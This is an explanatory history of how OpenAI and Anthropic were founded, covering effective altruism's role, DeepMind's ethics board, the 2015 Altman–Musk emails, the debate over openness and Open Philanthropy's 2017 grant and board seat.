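# The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, their ties to effective altruism, and how their missions changed

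## The two companies, effective altruism and what mission drift means

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models, meaning models among the most capable at a given time. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Both groups feared that advanced AI could do enormous harm, and thought the harm less likely if well-meaning people helped build it. They wrote a public purpose into their founding documents and devised unusual legal structures to protect it from investors. Some of their early money, staff and ideas came from people and groups close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

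Both companies are now very large. OpenAI's best-known product, the chatbot ChatGPT, had more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in one funding round (Verdict, *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*, 2026), and by November it had reportedly raised more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earns much of its revenue from customers who use them to write software. It listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. Its valuation on the first trading day was $1.75 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares (Gulf News, *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day*). The valuation based only on outstanding shares was about $1.3 trillion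 (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that appoints the board of OpenAI's company, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2026) argues that the leading AI companies all start from the premise that AI matters too much to leave to corporate incentives, but all settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. Checking this claim requires knowing who the founders' allies were, what the law lets outsiders enforce, and what would count as a departure from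 the mission.

### Effective altruism and the groups around it

Followers of effective altruism (EA) use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and try to act on the answers. The movement grew out of attempts to make charitable giving more rigorous. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which assesses charities using techniques the two had learned at a hedge fund. Two years later in Oxford, Toby Ord, Bernadette Young and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income. MacAskill (2019) recounts in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people chose the movement's name democratically on 3 December 2011, while setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism.

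MacAskill defines effective altruism as trying to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and using the findings to improve the world. He takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally, but calls this a tentative hypothesis. The definition includes no duty to make sacrifices, and in a 2015 survey 80% of the movement's leaders wanted to leave such a duty out.

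GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, created the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2019, by MacAskill's account, Good Ventures had potential assets of $14 billion and was giving away over $200 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. Individual donors were then sending a little over $90 million a year to GiveWell's top charities. Because so much money came from this one fortune, when Open Philanthropy's staff changed their minds about what mattered most, their advice could redirect a good share of the movement's funding.

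Effective altruism's interest in AI starts from impartiality, the principle that wellbeing counts equally whoever has it. Many effective altruists infer that wellbeing also counts equally whenever it occurs. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and their lives are also threatened by existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If the future could hold a trillion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, a million lives, which is more than most charities can hope to save. The underlying view, which philosophers call longtermism, is that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Part of the movement also judged, on empirical grounds, that AI was among the most likely causes of such a catastrophe and that very few people were working on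 the problem, so extra money would make a large difference.

A sceptic can reject any of these steps, doubting that merely possible people have claims on us, or that anybody can tell whether a grant has lowered the odds of extinction by one in a million or not at all. MacAskill answers part of this by insisting that evidence means more than randomised trials, since no trial could measure the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries. That is true, but it leaves the donor without feedback. In his own list of the movement's achievements for 2016, bednets protected 6.5 million children from malaria and campaigns spared 360 million hens from cages. The list gives no figure for AI, only "significant impetus" to technical safety research.

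Accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic often conflate three groups. The broadest consists of people worried about AI risk, who may have nothing else in common. The rationalist community is a narrower group whose members try to correct the biases in their own thinking. It formed around blogs, chiefly LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Yudkowsky's research institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates from 2000, eleven years before anyone used the phrase "effective altruism". The third group is self-described effective altruists. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* describes a community of people who make helping others a significant part of their lives and use evidence to decide how.

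An effective altruist may pay for bednets and find talk of AI catastrophe far-fetched. A rationalist may give nothing to charity, and a computer scientist may fear AI without having heard of either movement. Still, these groups overlap heavily. MacAskill lists both Karnofsky and Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, among the people who formally endorsed the Centre's definition. This affects what evidence about the two companies' history can prove. Musk spoke at an Effective Altruism Global conference in California in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, which shows that he had contact with the movement but not that he was a member. A giving pledge, a job at an EA organisation or a person's own description of themselves is much better evidence of membership. A grant shows a financial tie but not what the recipient believes.

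### Charity, ordinary company, public benefit corporation

In the United States, a charity is a tax-exempt nonprofit with a public purpose and no owners, and its directors may not take a share of its earnings. Because its beneficiary is the public at large, individuals generally can't sue when the board neglects that purpose; the state attorney general does so on their behalf. That is why critics of OpenAI's plan to restructure addressed their April 2025 letter, *Not for Private Gain*, to the attorneys general of Delaware and California (Weiss 2026). The signatories, who included three Nobel laureates, could only ask the attorneys general to act. Musk sued OpenAI himself, and Tallarita (2024) concluded from his lawsuit that well-intentioned planners find it very hard to commit a company to a social purpose that anyone can enforce.

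An ordinary company belongs to its stockholders. If its directors harm it, a stockholder can sue on the company's behalf in what is called a derivative suit, and Open Casebook notes that Delaware sets no minimum holding for this. But an ordinary company usually has no public purpose for its directors to neglect. Google DeepMind also professes a mission to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, but it is part of Alphabet, a traditional for-profit corporation, so its mission statement creates no special legal duty.

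A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public benefit. OpenAI's company and Anthropic are both PBCs under Delaware law. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific benefit in its certificate of incorporation. This duty is very easy to meet, since directors satisfy it if their decision is informed and disinterested and at least some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. They owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries as such. A PBC's board may therefore lawfully choose profit over purpose, as Tech Policy Press pointed out before OpenAI's conversion. Directors appointed by a nonprofit may do so too.

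Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. In a company worth $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. For a listed company, the threshold falls to $2 million of stock if that is less, which is about 20,600 shares at Anthropic's first-day closing price of $97.17. Going public has in this respect made the mission easier to defend in court, although many people regard it as a danger to a mission. It has also helped stockholders who think the board gives profit too little weight, because they can sue under the same provision.

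Reporting duties are also limited. The Delaware statute requires a PBC to issue a statement only every two years, and only to stockholders unless the company's own documents call for publication. Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, writes that a PBC must issue an annual benefit report to shareholders and the public, which is more than the statute requires. Delaware also does not give its attorney general independent standing to sue a PBC that strays from its mission, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), whereas Nevada does. OpenAI is a partial exception because a charity still sits above its company and the attorneys general can still act on the charity.

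### Mission drift and four kinds of change

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's actual priorities away from its stated founding purpose. The term became common in arguments about microfinance, which provides small loans to poor people. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for such lending, accused some lenders in 2011 of drifting towards profit. Their defenders replied that the lenders needed investors' capital to reach large numbers of poor people. Researchers could use loan size to measure drift, since larger loans tend to go to richer clients, but there is no equally simple measure for AI companies.

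Scholars disagree about what counts as mission drift. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, define it as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image, and they argue that it can be a healthy adaptation as well as a failure. Their definition would miss an organisation that hid its change of priorities well enough. Ignas Bruder's *From mission drift to practice drift* (2025), by contrast, describes a process that people inside the organisation neither intend nor notice. That fits slow changes of habit, but it would leave out any change that a board debated and approved, including several of the largest changes at OpenAI. The broader definition covers both deliberate and accidental changes of priorities, whether public or unseen.

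Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) raise a harder objection in *Anchors Aweigh?*. Many organisations have several missions at once. Some keep them in separate units, while others try to merge them, which leaves observers with no clear reference point for drift. Anthropic looks like the merged kind. Its sales growth serves the mission if selling Claude pays for safety research and gives the company influence over its rivals, but the same growth is evidence of drift if those effects are weak. Revenue figures alone can't settle how strong the effects are.

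It helps to separate four things that can change, because people offer evidence of one as proof of another.

The wording of the mission is the easiest to check. In its tax filing for 2022, OpenAI described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 omitted both "safely" and the clause about financial return. Ebrahim, who noticed the change, reads it as a sign that profit now ranks above safety. Fortune (2026) reported that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing. That seems too strong, because the goal Lévesque quotes from OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption is to develop digital intelligence in whatever way is "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without the word. The newer sentence also closely matches one in OpenAI's public charter of 2018. The edit is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's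 priorities. Ebrahim argues more convincingly that it is harder to hold a board to account for neglecting safety if the mission doesn't mention it.

An organisation can change its means without changing its purpose. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for its models, but taking investors' money does not by itself mean that a nonprofit has given up its aim. Mission drift concerns an organisation's priorities in practice, which show in how it allocates staff, money and computing power, and above all in what it does when safety and revenue conflict. Outsiders seldom see these choices directly. Ebrahim cites a report that OpenAI disbanded its "mission alignment" team, but a company that disbands a team may either move the work to other teams or drop it.

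Outsiders' power to enforce the mission can change without visibly affecting a company's conduct. Before OpenAI's 2025 conversion to a public benefit corporation (PBC), its governing documents put the charitable mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. A PBC's directors ordinarily have only to balance the two, though OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general requires them to consider the mission alone on questions of safety and security. Weaker enforcement removes an obstacle to drift but is not itself drift, and its effects may appear only years later, under different directors.

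A laboratory that promised at its founding to publish its research might later keep it secret because its leaders have come to think that publication would help others build dangerous systems. Ebrahim writes that OpenAI's original purpose was to benefit society, and that it meant to do so by making its findings public and royalty-free. On that account, openness was a means, and staying faithful to the purpose would require dropping it if it became harmful. If the founders had instead promised openness for its own sake, secrecy would abandon part of the purpose, even if the wording of the mission had not changed.

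What the laboratory withholds can show whether its priorities have changed. If safety is the reason for its secrecy, it should still publish harmless results, including ones useful to competitors, and share its findings about risks with outside researchers. A laboratory protecting its profits would withhold whatever is commercially valuable. The two motives are often hard to tell apart, because the most capable systems tend to be both the most dangerous and the most lucrative. The best evidence is therefore how the laboratory handles results that are valuable but safe, and warnings that are useful but embarrassing. It also matters whether leaders who think the research too dangerous to publish have slowed it down. Even if their motives are entirely good, outsiders now have less information for judging the laboratory's conduct, though their legal rights are the same as before.

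## Why DeepMind and OpenAI were founded

OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and especially to DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind's founders had also worried about AI and had tried to keep any one company from controlling the most powerful technology.

### DeepMind and its ethics board

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, founded DeepMind in November 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They meant to build AGI at a time when few investors took the idea seriously. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), all three had some connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. The founders believed that because they understood the risks, they were uniquely placed to protect the world. Suleyman told the reporters that he saw no contradiction in building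 a technology whose risks they recognized, since the goal was to "mitigate the downsides", not to stop it.

Thiel put in £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million, Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*. The investment is poor evidence that he worried about safety, because he had said in a 2009 talk that his biggest fear was that the great leap in machine intelligence would take too long, not that robots would rise up. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became a major funder of work on AI risk, did worry about safety, but he has said that his fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Musk also invested, after Hassabis pointed out to him over lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that superintelligent machines might follow human colonists to Mars.

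Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, he gave this up when large companies began bidding for researchers. Google had just won an auction for Professor Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students with a bid of $44 million. Hodson thinks DeepMind had enough cash to continue on its own. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about a book on Hassabis, Hassabis also disliked the time and effort fundraising took.

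The founders required any buyer to bar military use of DeepMind's technology and to let an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI technology. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, so the founders sold to Google for $650 million (Hodson puts the price at $600 million). According to the LessWrong review, they turned Facebook down because Hassabis decided that Mark Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The two reasons may both have mattered. If Facebook's refusal of the conditions was one of them, the founders gave up money for a safeguard, which is better evidence of their sincerity than a mission statement.

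The safeguard was weaker than it sounded. Hodson's sources described a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that put DeepMind's core AGI technology under the control of an Ethics Board whenever it was created. One source thought this gave DeepMind solid legal backing against its owner. But the board's authority covered a technology that did not yet exist, and someone would first have to decide that a system counted as AGI. One source said all three founders were on the board, but the contract and the other members' names stayed secret for years, so outsiders could not check whether the board did anything.

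DeepMind's health division showed how little a review panel could do. In 2016 Suleyman set up a panel of outside experts to oversee the division's work with British hospitals, and promised that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts or services. One panel member quit in December 2017, reportedly because he thought the panel was mostly for show; its chairman disagreed and called its governance radical. Google took over the division in November 2018, and the hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent.

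Meanwhile DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy. One of the founders' ideas was a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, as Alba and Love reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (2023). By August 2026 Hassabis had given up the title of DeepMind's chief executive, and nobody else had taken it. Google described his new role as expanded and devoted to science and long-term strategy,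 but three DeepMind engineers interviewed for Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) thought that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California.

DeepMind's founders had sold every share but kept a contract. Most of this happened after 2015, so it can't be why OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, but it does suggest their distrust was reasonable.

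### From Altman's email to the announcement

Sam Altman was running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and trains start-ups, when he wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015. He said he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he continued, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world while the researchers earned what people earn at a successful start-up. The project would also support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

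The exchange opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's responses to it. Each side had reason to release what helped its case, so the collection is incomplete, but it is still more reliable than what the founders have said since they fell out.

Altman made his proposal for what became OpenAI in May 2015, and Musk accepted a detailed version of it on 24 June. The best-known account of OpenAI's origin, which Metz and colleagues follow, begins later, at Musk's birthday party in July. There Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, an insult Musk later described as the last straw. A few weeks after the party, Musk dined with Altman and several researchers, and the dinner led to OpenAI. On 14 August, seven weeks after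 agreeing to help govern a rival to DeepMind, Musk attended the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, held in a room beside his office at SpaceX.

In June, Musk accepted Altman's short plan, replying only "Agree on all". The laboratory would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman called the version of the future that seemed safest. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". A group of seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building. The foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and when it was unclear what that meant, the decision would fall to five governors: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. The researchers would receive YC stock, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman expected a continuing discussion about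 which work to publish.

Moskovitz is the plan's one direct link to effective altruism. The link is easy to miss because the version of the email in Musk's legal complaint, reprinted in The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*, omits the names of Moskovitz, Gates and Omidyar. Altman gave no reason for choosing Moskovitz. Gates and Omidyar were also technology billionaires who gave away large sums, so Altman may simply have wanted rich philanthropists. The five proposed governors never took office as a group.

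By 20 November the plan was for a Delaware nonprofit whose board would include Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders elected by the board. Altman intended the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC and objected to paying people partly in YC stock, which he thought muddied their incentives. He also wrote that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company alongside a charity.

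OpenAI (2024) published this message during the lawsuit, under a heading to the effect that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start. Musk did question it, in two sentences about incentives, but he then helped to launch it. The email shows that, six months after Altman first suggested the charitable form, neither man considered it essential, but it doesn't show that Musk wanted investors to profit from AI in 2015.

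Money came up two days later. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the future chief technology officer, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce a commitment of $1 billion, a figure he chose partly for its effect on rivals and recruits, and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI announced that its funders had "committed $1 billion", but that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. More than eight years later, OpenAI (2024) reported that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which is roughly $135 million in total, or about one-seventh of the sum announced. In his complaint, Musk put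 his gifts at about $44 million.

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. It described itself as a nonprofit research company that aimed to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. OpenAI said it was needed because human-level AI could do immense good or damage and might arrive at an unpredictable time, when the world would need a leading institution that put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

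OpenAI's launch announcement may originally have included the word "safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted for the Future of Life Institute the same day, includes a copy in which AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". OpenAI's website now has only "as possible", as did a quotation on a blog six days after the launch. Somebody may have cut the word in the first week, or two versions may have circulated from the beginning. Without "safely", the announcement doesn't contain "safe" or "safety". It names nine researchers and engineers but describes no programme of safety research.

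### The founding argument

The case for OpenAI rested on four premises, which the founders never set out together but repeated separately in emails and interviews.

In his first message, Altman assumed that AI was coming whatever anyone did. Even if that is true, one more well-funded laboratory may bring it sooner and leave less time to make it safe. A critic on LessWrong made this point in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, arguing that having a close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous and that OpenAI's published results would help others catch up. It is hard to say how large the effect was in the early years. Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that the field lacked key ideas and that top people produced them. Many of the people OpenAI wanted already worked on AI at Google or Facebook, so hiring them partly moved research from one place to another. But the competition for them was new,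 and it was fierce from the first day. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000.

The founders also thought the main danger was that a single person or organisation would control AI. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that AI should not be "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex many rationalists read, quoted the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Altman mentioned two different dangers in one sentence, that a bad person or company would control a powerful AI and that nobody would control it, as if the same remedy served for both. His June plan was also hard to reconcile with the founders' worry about a single controller. An organisation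 that created the first general AI, owned it and let five people decide its use would itself be a single controller, at least until it gave the technology away.

OpenAI's founders feared that AI would have a single controller, so they inferred that distributing it widely would be safer. Altman argued that most humans are good and together restrain the few who are not, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. In a reply he drafted for a Wired fact checker in March 2016, Brockman stated that the agents would need "about the same capabilities" to hold one another in check. They would also need time, because if one person with a powerful AI can do irreversible harm before anybody responds, it doesn't help that most other people with such AIs mean well. Brockman added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

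Finally, the public had to trust the people doing the distributing, and the founders argued that it could because OpenAI was a charity. Altman told Levy that OpenAI was not a company "like a Google", so it could pursue what it believed best for humanity's future instead of enriching shareholders. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who studies the ethics of automation, doubted this within days of the launch. In *What will it take to build virtuous AI* (2015), he asked who gets to define a good outcome for all, and observed that removing a financial incentive doesn't necessarily remove the potential for things to go wrong. A charity has no shareholders, but it still needs money. Its directors can still want power or be mistaken, and the public generally can't sue them for it.

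### The dispute over openness

Alexander objected mainly to the third premise. He pictured AI research as a race between a Dr. Good, who tests a system until confident it is safe, and a Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage, because skipping the tests saves years. The best hope had been that the top researchers would understand the stakes and all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, their work no longer gives Dr. Good a lead, because even the most careless person in the world can download it and run it while Dr. Good is still testing.

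How bad this is depends on two questions. The first is whether AI would pass from modest to superhuman ability gradually or in a sudden jump, which Alexander, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, called a hard takeoff. He argued for a jump partly by pointing to evolution. Getting from cows to hominids with spears took some twenty million years, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. The second question is whether people can reliably make a powerful AI do what they mean. Openness is sensible if progress is slow and control is easy, since it prevents anyone from exploiting sole possession of the technology. But if progress is fast and control is hard, sharing the plans could be fatal, and there would be no time to correct the mistake. Alexander thought this second case likely enough to decide against openness, because he considered monopoly a lesser evil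 that governments knew how to deal with, while extinction would be permanent.

Slate Star Codex overstated some of this. AI has so far improved over years, not in a single month, which has given people some time to test and respond. Alexander was also quick to dismiss the danger of concentrated power. He was prepared to accept Google ruling the world as a lesser harm, but many people would not be. His argument about control does not depend on a sudden jump, though, because a developer who fully releases a system can't take it back after discovering a fault, even if the field is moving slowly.

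Viktoriya Krakovna, writing for the Future of Life Institute, reported in *Clopen AI* (2016) that the AI-safety community was divided. She thought many people were right to fear concentrated power. Bostrom was more cautious than Alexander. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), he judged that more openness would probably be good for society in the short term, but that its long-term effects were complex. Their value might depend on whether one aims to benefit people now alive or counts the wellbeing of future generations equally, which is the longtermist question. People who care mainly about the present have more reason to want AI's benefits soon.

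On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email that linked to Alexander's post and warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. He forwarded it to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Sutskever agreed that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

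This exchange weakens any claim that OpenAI's founders all promised openness for its own sake. Three weeks after the launch, its research director treated publication as a means and expected to give it up, and its co-chair agreed. Altman had already planned for a board veto over dangerous releases. In public, however, when Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, Altman had said that it would "just be open source and useable by everyone". Donors and recruits who believed that did not misunderstand him. Brockman was more candid in his answers for Wired in March. He allowed that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, but he did not mention recruitment.

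In his January 2016 email, Sutskever's only reason for sharing less research was that openness could help someone unscrupulous build AI. He did not mention protecting revenue, which OpenAI did not yet have, so the email does not justify all of OpenAI's later secrecy.

### Safety, rivalry and ambition

The founders' concern about safety looks sincere. Altman raised it privately, before there was any public to impress, and he proposed binding rules on the release of dangerous work. But the emails from 2015 are mostly about who will own AI, and hardly at all about how to keep an AI under anyone's control, the problem that most troubled Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Altman was also flexible about regulation. He wanted to delay a letter calling for it until the laboratory was under way, and was happy to leave Musk's name off it.

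Rivalry with Google turned the concern into an organisation. Altman mentioned Google in the third sentence of his first email, and DeepMind preoccupied Musk afterwards. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress", Musk wrote to Brockman in February 2016, adding that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Metz and colleagues report that Musk was also angry at having lost DeepMind to Google. Both fear and anger gave him reason to compete with DeepMind, so we can't tell from the emails which was stronger. Brockman had hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the discussion towards humanity winning instead of any one company. Within three months Musk was telling him that they would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

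The June plan shows Altman's and Musk's ambition most clearly. Altman proposed to build the first general AI, and Musk agreed within a day. If they had wanted only to keep Google from monopolising AI, they could have paid for safety research, backed academic laboratories or lobbied for regulation. They may have believed, perhaps rightly, that only the leading builder would have any influence, but people who badly wanted to build AI would also have found that the easiest thing to believe.

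Effective altruists did not found OpenAI. The announcement lists two co-chairs, nine founding researchers and engineers, and nine donors, including Thiel, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, Amazon's cloud business and the Indian company Infosys. It does not list Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy, which made its grant to OpenAI only in 2017. Dario Amodei, who had ties to the movement, was "on hand when OpenAI was born", Metz and colleagues write, but the announcement does not list him as a founder. Effective altruism is never mentioned in the 2015 emails, and neither is its characteristic reasoning about how much good a given dollar will do.

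OpenAI's founders and the effective altruism movement both drew on Bostrom's work. Alexander counted Musk, Altman and Thiel among the people who had read Bostrom and were deeply concerned about AI risk, so their decision dismayed him. He called OpenAI something like "an act of desperation", and hoped that its leaders would not skimp on safety research and would have a process for deciding which results to withhold.

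## How effective altruist funders and staff came into OpenAI

In March 2017, fifteen months after OpenAI's launch, effective altruism's richest grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year. As part of its effort to gain influence from inside, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance.

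### What Open Philanthropy wanted for its money

OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) proposed instead to support OpenAI's work in general, with Karnofsky getting a seat on the board. It expected the money alone to do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

Open Philanthropy thought transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, might arrive within twenty years. It reasoned that if this happened, the few laboratories able to build such AI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that only studied the risks. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the most likely to be among those laboratories. It also thought it was very hard to plan for events ten or more years away,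 so a funder would do better to work closely with one of these laboratories and be ready to react than to back one line of research and hope it mattered. Open Philanthropy was willing to invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact", so the grant could be worth making even if it would probably achieve little.

Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but its case that closeness would bring influence was weaker. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Apart from the board vote, this was an adviser's role, and it would work only as long as OpenAI's leaders wanted advice.

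In 2017 Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". It had disagreed with their emphasis on distributing AI broadly when OpenAI launched, and it listed Alexander's essay against openness among its sources. Since then OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected some in future. In its published reasoning, it did not consider whether $30 million, or its reputation, might help OpenAI build dangerous systems sooner.

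Open Philanthropy gave much less to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) than the $30 million it granted OpenAI. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and, in 2017, $3.75 million spread over three years. Open Philanthropy had doubted MIRI's approach and found its research hard to evaluate. It increased its funding largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Even then, it remained sceptical on balance after considering its advisers' opinions.

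Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and the $10 million a year it gave OpenAI would have been roughly four times everything MIRI spent. In return for its grant, OpenAI also gave Open Philanthropy a seat on the board of a laboratory that might build the technology, which MIRI couldn't offer. The difference in size therefore doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI's safety research was eight times as good.

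### Advisers and housemates

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The disclosure was candid, but Open Philanthropy did not say whether its advisers who worked for OpenAI had stood aside. It had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it consulted its advisers again before making the grant. At least two of them were paid by OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did also talk to other AI laboratories and to safety organisations, and in 2017 there can't have been many people who understood this research and had no connection with anybody doing it.

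Open Philanthropy counted its staff's informal ties with OpenAI as an advantage because they would help the two organisations communicate. This is plausible, since a director who lives with two of OpenAI's researchers will hear things an outsider would miss. But he may also find it harder to confront them, or to tell his own organisation that the arrangement isn't working. Karnofsky also ran Open Philanthropy, which would decide after three years whether to put more money into his partnership with OpenAI.

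### The price of an endorsement

Some people thought $30 million was a bargain, since it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had announced. The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI-safety grants combined.

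Several readers objected. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and another knew of nobody who trusted OpenAI more because of the grant. Hoffman replied that he was worried about newcomers who would be deciding where to donate or work a year later. He thought they would see that Open Philanthropy funded both OpenAI and its critics, and would take this for a consensus that OpenAI was good for safety. Open Philanthropy had had a similar concern in 2016, when it kept its grant to MIRI small partly because a larger one might signal more approval than it felt.

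Hoffman's premise about the money turned out to be wrong. A reader suggested at the time that OpenAI might receive far less than the billion dollars it had been pledged, and it did. Its nonprofit eventually raised about $135 million, so OpenAI had good reason to want Open Philanthropy's $30 million. If the total includes that grant, the grant made up more than a fifth of it.

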